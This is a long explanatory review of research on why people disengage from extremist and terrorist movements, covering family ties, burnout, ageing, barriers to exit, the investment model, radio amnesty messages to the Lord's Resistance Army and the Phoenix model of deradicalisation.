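Ties inside a movement can also help people leave, if someone they trust leaves first. AQ's wife and Sofyan followed him out, although the group ostracised them while he was in prison. They told Rahmah that they had been anxious but had chosen to trust him. Another member, Ali, told his wife before he formally renounced the ideology, and she accepted his decision even though his in-laws opposed it. He also persuaded his brother to renounce it. Rahmah argues that telling his wife beforehand helped, because relatives who hear such news from someone else are more likely to see it as a betrayal.

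Other things besides trust influenced the men. Prison managers and Indonesia's counterterrorism police arranged AQ's one-to-one conversations in prison with Ali and with another member. Prison had separated the men from the group, and religious books gave them arguments for leaving that they could accept as Muslims. Most of AQ's other followers stayed in the group.

Families also influence exit from far-right and nationalist groups. In the research that Windisch and colleagues reviewed, the strongest motive for leaving a militant racist or nationalist youth group was wanting to start a family. Across the whole review, parents, siblings and other close relatives appeared as an influence on exit in half of the studies, children in 14 percent and partners in about 10 percent. Chernov Hwang notes that former members of the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, also mentioned supportive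 families.

Having extremist relatives makes leaving harder. In *Contextualizing Disengagement*, Jensen, James and Yates (2020) compared 25 American far-right extremists who left with 25 who didn't. They found that barriers such as extremist family members, poor social mobility and past convictions determined which push and pull factors could help someone get out. A job offer might therefore help one man leave but not another whose brothers are in the movement.

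A finding about churchgoers in the review by Windisch and colleagues suggests how families leave extremist movements together. A change in parents' values had little effect on whether their children went to church, but when the parents stopped going, so did the children. Parents' example may influence children more than their arguments do, or the children may have had no one to take them. The far-right studies mostly record whether relationships mattered, not who followed whom, so they can't show whether friends leave one after another as AQ's followers did.

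### Families and former members as helpers

Kenney advises families to stay in touch with a relative who has joined an extremist group and to challenge the group's ideas, because this exposes the relative to other views and maintains a relationship outside the group.

According to Chernov Hwang, families are occasionally the reason someone leaves, but more often they encourage someone who is already considering it. When police arrested one member of Jemaah Islamiyah, his mother asked about his university studies. The head of the counterterrorism team promised that he could continue them in prison, and he had an accounting degree by the time he was released. Families also help people stay out of the movement after prison, but eight years in prison can leave a man estranged from his relatives, so she recommends counselling in some cases.

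Former members have first-hand knowledge of the group that most parents lack. Four of Kenney's interviewees had gone on to work in preventing violent extremism. He proposes that former activists volunteer to befriend young people who are being drawn in, share meals with them and talk about the group's constant demands for time and money. The volunteers could also assure them that leaving wouldn't mean giving up their beliefs. He doesn't expect this to work on veteran members, who regard former members in prevention work as apostates doing it for money.

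Ali Imron's half-brother Ali Fauzi, a former jihadist trainer, runs a mutual aid society in the Indonesian district of Lamongan. It began with veterans of several conflicts and later admitted the families of imprisoned terrorists. Members breed goats, get help with school fees and meet to reconsider their old views. Chernov Hwang credits the society for the absence of an ISIS cell in the district. It is hard to know whether she is right without comparing Lamongan to similar districts. Ali Fauzi's history shows that people with brothers in the movement can still leave.

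### Which comes first, the tie or the doubt?

A new friend outside the movement may cause a member to leave by raising doubts he didn't have before. Alternatively, a member who already has doubts may skip meetings and make friends outside in the free evenings. In both cases, he may sincerely credit the friend when he explains why he left.

For one founding member of Jemaah Islamiyah, the tipping point was having to drive the group's leader around Borneo while his own wife was in labour with their second child. He realised that the non-political Salafis he had befriended, who were also strict Muslims, would never have asked this of him. They gave him a standard by which to judge his leaders, but he had already been growing closer to them before the drive, so his friendships and his doubts may well have strengthened each other.

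The pattern in Chernov Hwang's interviews is striking, but it also doesn't show whether parents' views came before their children's decisions. Parents may adapt to what their children do. A mother with mixed feelings might come to support her son if he quits and defend him if he carries on. It would help to know how many members stayed violent even though their parents opposed it.

Older ties are better evidence than new ones that relationships cause members to leave, because a member who already has doubts may make new friends as a result. Doubts may also lead him to talk to his family more often, so the finding that disapproving relatives helped draw out British activists is only somewhat stronger evidence of cause than the finding about new friends in Indonesia.

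Memory adds to the difficulty. *Becoming, Belonging and Leaving*, a study of people who had left the Swedish neo-Nazi movement five or ten years earlier, found that their present relationships and work influenced how they told the story. Some researchers therefore also ask people who knew them. Mattsson and Johansson (2019), in *Leaving Hate Behind*, included the accounts of parents, siblings and teachers alongside those of former Swedish neo-Nazis. A study presented by NSI (2021) used interviews with 36 former extremists, relatives and friends to reconstruct 32 cases, 24 of them involving white supremacists. It borrowed from the "psychological autopsy", in which investigators reconstruct a dead person's life from the accounts of those who knew them. A sister might remember that her brother stopped going to meetings months before he met his girlfriend. But relatives may also exaggerate how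 much they helped someone leave.

Researchers could better tell whether doubts or friendships change first by interviewing members repeatedly while they are still active and recording both each time. This is feasible, since Kenney met seven activists before they left and Chernov Hwang went back to some of her interviewees up to five times. But researchers would need larger samples and would have to keep in touch with more of the people they interview.

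Even the right order of events wouldn't prove cause. A job in another town could bring a member new friends and also take him away from his comrades. The most persuasive evidence would come from ties that change for reasons unrelated to the member's doubts, for example when a cousin moves nearby or a prison assigns cells by which beds are free. Researchers could compare those members with similar ones whose ties did not change. The prison conversations in Bima look a little like this, because the authorities arranged them, but officials presumably chose men they thought would listen.

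Parents have reason to stay in contact with a son in an extremist movement, even before researchers know whether contact causes doubt or doubt comes first. Contact may lead him to doubt the movement, and he will need somewhere to live when he leaves.

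## Burnout, ageing and changes in a member's life

Some members leave because they are worn out, or because their lives have changed since they joined. Burnout, a term first used for overworked health professionals, here means lasting physical or emotional exhaustion from high-risk activity. Altier and colleagues cite research in which burnout was a key reason members left ETA, the Basque separatist group, and led several members of the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing group, to leave sooner.

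Someone can burn out without becoming disillusioned. A courier who hasn't slept properly for a year may still think her leaders are honest and the cause is right. This could affect how long an exit lasts, because she might return after six months' rest.

Years of work without results tire members and give them reason to doubt the group's strategy, and many have both problems. The activists who burned out in al-Muhajiroun were under pressure from the police and their own relatives, according to Peace Science Digest, and they could make little progress towards their goals in a non-Muslim country. Members of Jemaah Islamiyah burned out less often, perhaps because they could go inactive without losing their friends.

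### What wears members out

In *Psychological Distress, Terrorist Involvement and Disengagement from Terrorism*, Corner and Gill (2019) coded 97 autobiographies by 91 people, most of them nationalist or left-wing militants. They looked for signs of psychological distress, such as suicidal thoughts or long periods of misery, and for the experiences that came before and after it. Their comparison covers 109 cases, apparently because some of the autobiographers had belonged to more than one group.

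| Experience while involved | With psychological distress (50 cases) | Without (59 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 52% | 20% |
| Trouble living in secret | 42% | 14% |
| Regret over their own or the group's actions | 34% | 12% |
| Guilt over their own or the group's actions | 32% | 10% |
| Trouble coping with their role | 20% | 7% |

These figures imply burnout in 38 of the 109 cases, or about 35 percent. Surprisingly, distress was not significantly more common among authors who had held a violent role, been victims of violence or gone to prison. Corner and Gill conclude that how people perceive such experiences matters more than whether they have them. The figures for guilt and regret fit that conclusion, although a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

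They also measured how closely one experience followed another in each life, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the second came immediately after the first. Among the distressed authors, burnout scored 1 after regret and 0.96 after guilt. Among the others, burnout did not follow or precede any other experience in the table. Some militants may therefore burn out from guilt and regret over what they have done, while others may simply be tired. However, the order of events depends on the authors' memories.

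Life inside the group adds to the strain. Corner and Gill review earlier research that describes rivalry between members, punishment of rule-breakers, and pressure to agree with an apparently unanimous majority, which can lead to paranoia and aggression. Distressed authors were also more likely to say that fear of harm from other members was one reason they left.

Burnout takes time, and some people leave before it can develop. *Suburban Bliss or Disillusionment* (Van der Heide and Huurman, 2016) examines public accounts of 27 people who had left ISIS. None of them named burnout as a reason. Nine said they could not cope with the effects of violence. One of the nine, a 22-year-old Syrian called Abu Ibrahim, decided to leave after he saw ISIS hang a friend. Burnout probably matters more in movements where people can serve for years than in a war zone, where seeing one execution can lead a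 recruit to leave.

### What "maturing out" could mean

Criminologists have shown that offending declines with age and often stops, but they disagree about why. Some former extremists say they "grew out of it", but that doesn't explain why they left, because several things change as people get older.

One reason members leave as they get older is that they lose energy and their taste for risk. *Developmental milestones and terrorism* argues that young people's thrill-seeking can make terrorism attractive, citing ISIS videos that promised adventure and conquest. A recruit who joined for excitement has less reason to stay once he no longer wants it. Some criminologists think burnout also becomes more likely with age.

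Members also take on obligations as they get older. Altier and colleagues review research on gangs that links growing up to having a family and a job, which then prompt members to leave. A 30-year-old father may have as much energy as he did at 20 but need it for his family.

Experience could lead even a member with no family and plenty of energy to leave. The criminologist Neal Shover argues that older offenders stop because they have become better at weighing consequences. Altier and colleagues think this may also apply to seasoned terrorists. For example, someone who has seen several campaigns fail is better placed than a new recruit to judge the next one.

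Finally, a longer membership gives every other cause of exit more time to take effect. If members have a constant 10 percent chance of leaving each year, whether because of an arrest, a quarrel or a move to another town, about 65 percent of those who joined together will have left after ten years. Those who remain will be ten years older, and it will look as though people mature out of the movement, even though age had no effect.

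If declining energy drives people out, a man who joins at 40 should leave sooner after joining than a 20-year-old recruit. If only time in the movement matters, the two should leave at the same rate. Researchers could also isolate the effect of having children by comparing parents and non-parents of the same age and length of membership. The term "maturing out" describes a pattern, and researchers would need comparisons like these to explain it.

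### How old extremist offenders are

Involvement in ordinary violent crime rises from late childhood, peaks between ages 16 and 19, and then falls, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. Extremist offenders fit this curve only loosely. *Terrorist Age-Crime Curve* (2016) examined more than 600 American offenders inspired by Hamas, Hezbollah or al-Qaeda and found that their violence peaked later and was spread over a wider range of ages.

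More recent American figures are similar. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), from a research consortium led by the University of Maryland, covers 317 terrorism crimes between January 2023 and July 2024, including failed and foiled attacks. The perpetrators' median age was 34, and about 70 percent were 30 or older. Eleven were over 60, and only seven were under 18. But the United States has far more people over 60 than teenagers old enough to plan an attack, so the rate per person may still be higher among the teenagers.

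British far-right offenders look much younger. Lawrence (2026), writing for the campaign group HOPE not hate, counts 19 people convicted of far-right terrorism offences in 2025, of whom 47 percent were 25 or younger at sentencing. These offences include promoting terrorism as well as committing it. The ages are much higher if we count only completed attacks. Wells (2023), in *The Growing Concern Over Older Far-Right Terrorists*, describes five far-right attacks in Britain between 2016 and 2022, all by men aged 47 to 66. The three suspects he lists in far-right plots that the authorities disrupted from 2017 onwards were aged 18 to 22.

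None of these figures shows when people leave, because the ages of offenders depend on when people start as well as when they stop. If a group recruited only 40-year-olds, its offences would peak at a late age even if every recruit quit within a year. To learn whether extremists leave as they mature, researchers need to know how old members were when they joined and how long they stayed.

### Partners, children and jobs

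In their work on ordinary crime, the criminologists John Laub and Robert Sampson argue that a marriage or a steady job creates obligations that give an offender more to lose by committing further crimes. It also changes his routine, since someone who gets up for work and spends his evenings at home sees less of the friends he used to offend with. Altier and colleagues report that marriage and employment consistently predict leaving crime and gangs.

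Former members of both al-Muhajiroun and Jemaah Islamiyah say that as they turned to careers and children, they were no longer willing or available to take the risks that had attracted them when they were younger.

Even so, the study of 87 memoirs found that people who leave terrorism cite pull factors less often than push factors. The imbalance is greater in the ISIS accounts, where Van der Heide and Huurman recorded 33 reasons for leaving, 27 of them push factors. Nobody in those accounts named ageing, a good marriage or stable work.

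ISIS was unusual, however. Its members often married and had children inside the caliphate, and the group gave them jobs, so neither family nor work necessarily drew them away. Many had little contact with relatives at home. They were also young, with a median age of 26 among the 17 whose ages are known. Most of the accounts came from journalists, who may have asked more about the horrors of the caliphate than about the life people hoped to return to.

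Counting reasons for leaving can also hide a family's influence. Adam Brookman, a 39-year-old Australian, said he had gone to Syria to provide humanitarian aid. When he found that ISIS would not let him, he felt he could no longer justify being away from his family. Van der Heide and Huurman coded this as unmet expectations, a push factor. But without a family at home, he might have looked for aid work elsewhere in Syria.

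Altier and colleagues suggest push factors may matter more early on and pull factors later, once disillusionment has set in. If they are right, a member might lose respect for his leaders over three years, then leave when his daughter is born. He could truthfully say he left because of the leaders, even though he left at that time because of the birth.

The effect of marriage depends largely on the partner. A marriage within the movement, like Sofyan's in Bima, makes leaving harder. Research on new religious movements, which Altier and colleagues also review, found that marriage and sexual relationships often led people to leave, particularly when the partner was devoted to another faith. Parenthood has less predictable effects. A child gives a member a reason to avoid prison, but can also be a reason to stay if the movement runs its own school.

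A man who is already tired of police raids may look for a wife in the hope of a quieter life, so a wedding before an exit doesn't prove that the marriage caused it. The same problem applies to new friendships.

### When more time means more commitment

People do not reliably mature out of extremism, as some militants are old. According to Wells, the oldest known terrorist attacker was an 88-year-old white supremacist who attacked the Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington in 2009. Most of al-Muhajiroun's veterans also stayed in the group as they grew older.

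The five British attackers are weaker evidence against maturing out than they seem, because most were not known to have been long-serving members of any group. All five acted alone, and as far as Wells could establish, most had few direct links to organised groups. Their cases show that people can take up extremism late, not that members fail to grow out of it. Darren Osborne, who was 47 when he drove a van into worshippers near a London mosque in 2017, had become radicalised within weeks of watching a television drama-documentary.

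Thomas Mair is the exception, because he did not leave extremism as he aged. In 1991 he wrote to a South African far-right magazine about his hope that the white race would prevail, and 25 years later, at the age of 52, he murdered the British MP Jo Cox. He had never had a job or a girlfriend and had no friends, so he had gone through none of the usual turning points. He mostly read and collected material on his own, so he had no comrades to quarrel with or clandestine duties to exhaust him.

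Osborne, by contrast, had a long-term partner and four children, and another of the attackers, Vincent Fuller, also had four. Andrew Leak, who firebombed a migrant centre at 66, was a grandfather. Having a family clearly isn't enough to prevent violence. In Laub and Sampson's theory, a family's influence depends on the strength of the bond and the obligations that come with it, and we can tell little about either from a list of relatives.

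Older members may also have fewer alternatives. Someone who leaves at 22 can go to college or learn a trade without much explanation. A man who has spent 20 years underground may have no qualifications, no savings and no friends outside the movement, and he will also have put years into it that he cannot get back. Members therefore tend to become less committed over time when their ties outside the movement grow and their work inside it becomes more exhausting. They tend to become more committed when the movement supplies their income, friends and marriages, and when promotion takes them away from the most tiring and dangerous work.

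A movement's veterans can also look more committed than its recruits even if nobody's commitment has changed. If 50 of 100 recruits have a 20 percent chance of leaving each year and the other 50 have a 2 percent chance, about 11 will leave in the first year. After ten years, about 46 will remain, 41 of them from the group that was less likely to leave. The yearly rate of leaving will have fallen from 11 percent to about 4 percent because most of the people inclined to leave will already have gone. Anyone who interviewed the remaining 46 might wrongly conclude that long service had made them loyal.

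## Why unhappy members stay

Kenney and Chernov Hwang found that members who stay in a movement can have grievances too, so unhappiness alone doesn't predict who will leave. In a review of research published after 2017, CREST found that opportunity, such as a new career or a new life with a family, consistently distinguishes people who have physically left from those who have left only psychologically. A member who despises his leaders but would have nowhere to live without them may keep attending meetings for years.

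### The investment model

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues developed the investment model, which they first tested on personal relationships, to explain why people stay or leave. Altier and colleagues suggest using it to explain why the same disappointment drives one terrorist out but not another. The formula is:

Commitment = Satisfaction − Alternatives + Investments

Commitment means how likely a person is to stay and how bound to the group he feels. Satisfaction depends on the rewards of membership, such as friendship or a sense of achievement, minus its costs, such as danger or quarrels, all compared with what he expected:

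Satisfaction = Actual (Rewards − Costs) − Expected (Rewards − Costs)

A recruit who expected to fight will feel cheated by guard duty, while one who expected to be bored will not. Alternatives are how good a member's life could be elsewhere, including a job, a marriage or a supportive family. Investments are what he has put into the group, such as time and money, and what he would lose by leaving, such as friends.

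Suppose we score each factor out of 10 and give all three equal weight. The people and numbers here are invented.

| | Satisfaction | Investments | Alternatives | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 3 | 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Veteran | 3 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Veteran who loses all satisfaction | 0 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Veteran with the recruit's alternatives | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Veteran with the best possible alternatives | 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
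| Veteran with no investments | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The recruit and the veteran are equally unhappy, but their commitment differs by 12 points. The recruit's negative score means that he is much more likely to leave than the veteran. It doesn't mean that he will leave, because the formula has no cut-off.

Making the veteran even unhappier would achieve little, because his satisfaction is already low. Removing his investments would do the most to make him leave, but nobody can give him back his years in the movement. Improving his alternatives is therefore the most useful change anyone could make. Some of his investments can change too, since Altier and colleagues count friendships and threats against leavers as investments. A job in a distant town, where his former comrades can't find him, might both improve his alternatives and reduce the threat.

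Using equal weights means assuming that a point of satisfaction matters exactly as much as a point of alternatives or investments for everyone. Altier and colleagues cite research suggesting that satisfaction predicts exit better than alternatives do. If satisfaction counted double, losing all of it would lower the veteran's score by 6 points, still less than the 8 points from the best possible alternatives. Satisfaction would have to count almost three times as much as alternatives for its loss to have the larger effect. Adding the factors together also means assuming that a job offer reduces commitment by the same amount whether or not the member is disillusioned.

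The model has done well in studies outside extremism. Altier and colleagues cite Le and Agnew, who pooled 52 studies with 11,582 participants. The model's factors explained more than two-thirds of the variation in commitment, and commitment closely tracked whether people stayed or left. Researchers have applied the model to romantic relationships, jobs, university courses and hobbies. Rusbult also used it to study people who remain with abusive partners, which may be a closer parallel to life in an armed group. But Altier and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs testing on terrorists. It also describes a single moment, so it can't show how a quarrel one year helps lead someone to leave three years later.

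The categories also overlap. A friendship within the group is both a reward and an investment, so a researcher could count it twice. The formula also has no obvious place for duty. Organisational psychologists call it "normative commitment" when people stay because they feel obliged to, however dissatisfied they are. Jemaah Islamiyah's principle of obedience probably made some members feel obliged to stay.

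### The barriers

Most exit barriers make the alternatives worse or add to what a member would lose by leaving. They differ in who could remove them.

Fear of reprisal is the most obvious barrier to leaving. In the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began in northern Uganda, any hint of disloyalty could mean death, according to *Rebel radio* (2020), a research summary from the American Economic Association. Such a threat also makes it dangerous to confide in anyone, so a doubter may not realise how many of his comrades want to leave too. Altier and colleagues review research on gangs that points to the lack of a "receiving group", people outside who would take a former member in and protect him from his old associates. A member who has lost touch with everyone outside has no such protection.

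The threat of prosecution can push a member out or keep him in, depending on whether leaving would remove it. TM, the Ku Klux Klan leader, could reduce his risk of prison by resigning, but a bomber wanted for murder can't. If the bomber surrenders, he may go to prison sooner than if he stays in hiding. Leaders may be held responsible for even more crimes. An amnesty removes this barrier, but only for those who know about it and believe it. Altier and colleagues cite a warning from research on ETA that amnesty and financial help make leaving easier only for people who have already considered it.

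Poverty keeps members from leaving when they depend on the movement for their income. The sociologist Helen Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had left roles such as spouse, priest or convict, and found that people thinking of leaving considered whether their skills would be useful elsewhere. A propagandist who can edit video has much more to offer an employer than a man whose only experience is guarding hostages.

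Stigma makes it harder for former members to find work, housing and friends, which gives members who expect these problems a reason to stay. For *Risk and Rehabilitation* (2024), Jensen, Doody and Akers interviewed American probation officers, service providers and people who had been through the justice system because of their links to extremism. Former members had trouble finding jobs and homes, and were distressed that the public doubted they had really changed. Many also found it lonely to cut off old friends and hard to make new ones.

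LRA fighters had reason to fear rejection by their own villages. The group had forced many recruits to kill relatives and friends during their abduction, and AEA reports that villagers were often reluctant to forgive, hire or work alongside them.

A criminal record creates difficulties even when nobody holds the person's past against him. Courts or probation officers may restrict a former prisoner's internet use, which rules out many jobs. Probation officers told Jensen, Doody and Akers that they often struggled to find mental health clinicians willing to treat people convicted of extremist crimes, mainly because the clinicians worried about safety and liability. Providers who had worked with such clients considered these worries understandable but unwarranted. Some restrictions meant to keep former extremists out of trouble may therefore make it harder for them to build another life.

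Finally, people who leave can lose their sense of who they are. Ebaugh's interviewees often felt "rootless" after leaving a role. Society Today's *From Extremist to Ex-Extremist* summarises research by DeMichele, Simi and Blee on nearly 50 former extremists, for whom leaving was an intense struggle over identity and emotions. The struggle can continue after formal support ends. In *Former Right-Wing Extremists' Continued Struggle for Self-transformation After an Exit Program*, Christensen (2019) followed former members during and after an exit programme, and argues that sensitivities they had developed in the far-right scene endured. However, all these people did leave, so we can't learn from their accounts how many others stay because they fear losing their identity.

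### Prison records and extremist relatives

A given barrier to leaving holds some members back more than others. The best evidence is Jensen and colleagues' comparison of American far-right extremists who left with others who stayed. *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Disengagement and Deradicalization* (Jensen and Simi, 2019) describes the larger project that produced this comparison.

The project began with a database of 1,473 American extremists of all kinds. The researchers found 300 who, according to public sources, had stopped offending, left a group or given up their beliefs. About 61 percent of these had little education, and 57 percent had belonged to a close-knit group that included a friend, relative or partner. Thirty-six percent had a criminal record unrelated to ideology, 31 percent had an unstable work history, 18 percent abused drugs or alcohol, and 5 percent had a mental illness.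 Nearly 80 percent of the far-right extremists had problems with education or work. A third of the sample disengaged within a year of what the National Institute of Justice's *Domestic Extremism* (2022) calls their initial extremist event, while about a quarter took ten years or more.

These percentages don't show that the barriers kept anyone in, because all 300 people had left in some way. They also exclude people whose information was missing. Only 24 percent of the sample mentioned disillusionment with their group, whereas about half had children or improved their economic position. In the memoirs, disillusionment is much more prominent than family or work. This difference may arise because the researchers relied on court records, biographies and news reports, which are more likely to mention a birth or a new job than a private disappointment.

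The comparison of 50 far-right cases is more informative because half of the people in it stayed. Researchers recorded whether each person had experienced each of 24 barriers, push factors and pull factors. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Unlike the investment model's formula, it can detect a factor that matters only in combination with another.

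The main difference was between people who had been in prison and people who had not.

| | Had been in prison | Had not been in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Main barriers | Poor education and work prospects, substance abuse, trauma, mental illness | Prestige or money from the movement, relatives or partners in it |
| What helped people leave | Disillusionment or a break with extremist relatives, but only together with better work or education, or with treatment | A good relationship with someone from an out-group, often together with a non-extremist partner and disillusionment |
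| Role of better work or education | Needed for other factors to have an effect | None found |

Former prisoners who had become disillusioned with their group therefore also needed a job, a qualification or treatment for addiction to leave. Better job prospects made no apparent difference for members who had never been in prison, perhaps because they were not short of work.

Having children helped people leave only if they had already begun to doubt the movement. Those without doubts became more committed, because they felt a duty as parents to protect the next generation from racial integration. A caseworker who encouraged a convinced white supremacist to start a family could therefore make things worse.

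Jensen and Simi call a good relationship with a member of an out-group a necessary condition for leaving among those without a prison record. In this kind of analysis, "necessary" means that the condition was present in all or nearly all of the exits. It doesn't mean that the friendship caused them, since the doubts may have come first. The sample of 50 people is also very small for 24 factors, which give nearly 17 million possible combinations when each can be present or absent. Jensen and Simi worked in several steps to keep the analysis manageable, but some of the patterns could still be coincidences.

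Combinations of barriers also matter. In their 2024 report, Jensen and colleagues found that people who had both been in prison and come from extremist families were significantly less likely to disengage. Finding a job would not separate such a man from his brothers. If he broke with them, he would still need work, and he might lose the only people willing to give him a room.

### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

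People who leave may differ from those who stay in ways that researchers haven't recorded, so comparing the two groups can't prove that removing a barrier makes people leave. A study of radio broadcasts in central Africa comes closer to proving this.

Joseph Kony formed the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in 1988 from the remnants of several failed insurgencies. It became notorious for abducting children and making them fight, and at its height had as many as 3,000 members. In 2000 Uganda offered amnesty to any LRA fighter who gave up violence, but many were still afraid to go home. Two radio stations in northern Uganda began broadcasting "come home" programmes in which parents told their children they would be welcome and forgiven. Former fighters also told those still in the bush that they were healthy and free. Other messages explained the amnesty and how to surrender safely.

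In 2008 a military offensive scattered the LRA across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. After that, radio was the only way to reach most fighters, and the United Nations and charities helped build or expand local stations. In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) used this expansion to measure the effects of the messages broadcast to fighters.

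The researchers compared places where the landscape caused differences in radio reception. Hills block FM signals, so two places at a similar distance from an antenna can have very different reception for reasons unrelated to the war. Comparing places with and without a station could have been misleading, because organisations may have put stations where the LRA was most active. An earlier working paper by Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) explains the method in detail. The researchers divided the region into squares of 14 by 14 kilometres and followed each one from 2008 to 2015, while 19 stations broadcast the messages. They calculated how much messaging reached each square every year, including where signals from several stations overlapped, and compared this with records of LRA attacks, deaths and returnees.

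AEA reports their estimate that the messages accounted for 297 of the 2,073 returnees in the data, about 14 percent, and prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1 percent. In the working paper, the same increase raised the number of returnees by 1 percent and reduced deaths by 3 percent. Small amounts of messaging had a negligible effect in that paper, while more than an hour a day raised returns by 6 percent and reduced deaths by almost 15 percent.

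The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The working paper attributed 520 returnees and at least 2,222 prevented deaths to the messages, about twice the published totals, so the estimates evidently depend a good deal on the researchers' methods. But the results held when the researchers accounted for military activity, mobile phone coverage and ordinary radio. Imaginary stations placed at random on the map had no effect, as one would expect if the real broadcasts were responsible.

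The broadcasts changed what fighters knew or believed about the amnesty and about how forgiving the villages were, without changing either one. This suggests that a barrier can keep people from leaving even after a government has removed it, if they don't know or believe it is gone. The messages seem to have reached most fighters. In a survey of former fighters in northern Congo, Armand and colleagues found that more than 95 percent had heard them or learned about them from other members. Everyone in this survey had left, however, and those who stayed may have heard less.

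The study can't separate the effect of the practical information from that of the emotional appeals. Armand himself emphasises the attempt to change fighters' feelings. A mother's plea may make her son homesick, but he also learns from it that she is alive and would take him back, so it can both increase his wish to leave and lower a barrier to leaving.

The messages also worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when groundnut prices were high. The researchers could not establish exactly why, but more valuable cotton might have given returning fighters better prospects of work, while more valuable groundnuts might have made looting more profitable. Both explanations would fit the investment model, because better work prospects improve the alternatives to the group and more profitable looting increases its rewards.

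The effect of messages may also depend on military pressure. In Ross's *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?*, a staff member of Invisible Children, an American charity that supported the broadcasts, says that fighters rarely defect when nobody is threatening the group. Armand and colleagues took account of military activity, which helps to show that the messages had an effect of their own, but not that they would have worked on a group that felt safe.

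Abducted fighters also differ from volunteers in ways that probably made the messages more effective. The count of returnees includes people who escaped from captivity. Someone the LRA abducted at 12 didn't join for the rewards, so he may stay mainly because he is afraid to run and doubts that anyone would take him back. A credible promise of amnesty and forgiveness addresses both fears. A volunteer may stay because he believes in the cause or enjoys the life, and such a promise changes neither. His family may also find him harder to forgive, since nobody forced him to join.

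The difference isn't absolute, because the LRA indoctrinated the children it took, and some will have come to believe in it. Organisations have used similar broadcasts against the FARC, which had many volunteers, and against the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The broadcasts would be less useful to an American neo-Nazi who already knows he can legally quit and knows how to get home. If he is unhappy and still stays, he may need a job, or a home where his old friends won't find him.

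## How beliefs change during and after exit

People who leave an extremist movement may change their beliefs before they go, after they go or not at all. Lukas of Die Rechte began to doubt while he was still active, the Klan leader TM lost his beliefs years after he retired, and Janet Louise kept hers.

Nobody knows how common each pattern is. Loss of faith played no role in about seven in ten of the decisions to leave described in the memoirs. Change after exit would be by far the most common pattern if nearly all of those people later stopped believing, but if few did, most of those who ever changed would have done so before they left. CREST's *Model synopsis* lists the timing of disengagement and deradicalization among the subjects researchers lack data on.

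Some former members say their beliefs took years to change. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) quotes Carter, who had lived in a white supremacist group's paramilitary compound in the United States. He said it took him less than two years to learn to hate and nine to unlearn it. The group had taught him through daily Bible study, and for years afterwards he avoided the Bible because he could only read it the way the group had taught him.

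### The Phoenix Model

*A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* (Morrison, Silke and colleagues, 2021) screened more than 83,000 documents and found 95 reports that met its criteria for coding. Only 29 were good enough for full analysis, which identified eleven themes. *The Phoenix model of disengagement and deradicalisation from terrorism and violent extremism* (Silke, Morrison and Maiberg, 2021) uses those themes to model how people leave extremist movements and change their beliefs.

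In the model, catalysts can set off a change, and filters affect whether they do. The model centres on a gradual change of identity, meaning a person's sense of who they are.

Relatives and friends can be catalysts when they challenge a member's ideas while also supporting him. Staff of exit programmes can help too, as can former members, whom eight of the 29 studies discussed. Former members have credibility and can act as role models, and the work seems to help them stay out. But according to CREST's summary of the review, no study has clearly measured how effective former members are.

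Disillusionment and mental health problems are the psychological factors that prompt people to leave extremist movements. Stress and burnout are the mental health problems most closely linked to leaving, while trauma can make it harder to build a new life afterwards.

Prison is the only catalyst the review found in a member's surroundings. It separates him from his comrades, gives him time to think and may offer him a programme. The review contrasts this with prison's reputation for radicalising people. But it covered research on leaving, so it was more likely to include prisoners who left than prisoners who became more extreme.

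Trust, perceived opportunity and security are the three filters that affect whether an offer of help succeeds. Morrison, Silke and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The role of (dis)trust in disengagement and deradicalisation* that an offer is more likely to succeed when it comes from someone the member trusts. He may accept a flat and a job from his aunt but refuse the same offer from a police officer who he suspects wants an informer. He also has to believe that the opportunity is real and will last, and that his old comrades won't hurt him or his family.

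A member may reject his extremist identity, take up another identity, or keep many of his old values in a peaceful form. For example, a militant who sees himself as a defender of his people might become a community worker. The model is named for the finding that older parts of a person's identity, which the movement had suppressed, often re-emerge. The remaining theme, reintegration, covers the stigma former members face and the practical and psychological support they need.

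The model does little to show when beliefs change, because it treats disengagement and deradicalization together. It can also fit almost any exit, since its catalysts may work together or alone. It doesn't independently confirm the studies of memoirs, burnout and organisational distrust, because all three are among the 29 studies it draws on. With one notable exception, the research rarely used comparison groups.

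### Kindness from someone the movement hates

RAND's study of 32 radicalised Americans drew on relatives and friends as well as former members. Brown (2022), in *Research on Domestic Radicalization to Violent Extremism*, reports that 20 of the 32 had left and given up their beliefs, while six had left but were still changing.

RAND's *Violent Extremism in America* (2021) describes two stages, leaving an extremist group and giving up its beliefs. People most often left because of disillusionment. Giving up the beliefs usually involved a good experience with people unlike themselves, such as unexpected kindness, or help at a difficult time, from a member of the group they hated.

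Brown counts disillusionment and burnout in 14 cases, 13 involving white supremacists and one involving an Islamic extremist. *Violent Extremism in America* (Brown and Helmus, 2021), a briefing on the same study, puts the number at 15. It quotes a former white supremacist who had marched against immigrants for bringing drugs into the country, though he and his comrades were taking drugs themselves at the time.

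Other people helped in 22 of the cases, and in 11 of those an institution such as a religious group, a charity or the police organised the help. People also described their own efforts to leave in 22 cases, so at least 12 cases must have involved both help and their own efforts. Successful helpers offered some mix of contact with other cultures, emotional support, and financial or domestic stability, which makes it hard to tell what mattered most. For example, a black colleague who gives a white supremacist a spare room for a month provides all three.

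Kindness from a supposed enemy may be persuasive because it contradicts what the movement has taught its members to expect. If a Jewish neighbour drives a neo-Nazi's mother to hospital, the neo-Nazi has to explain it somehow. He could decide that he was wrong about Jews, or he could decide that this neighbour is an exception and keep his beliefs.

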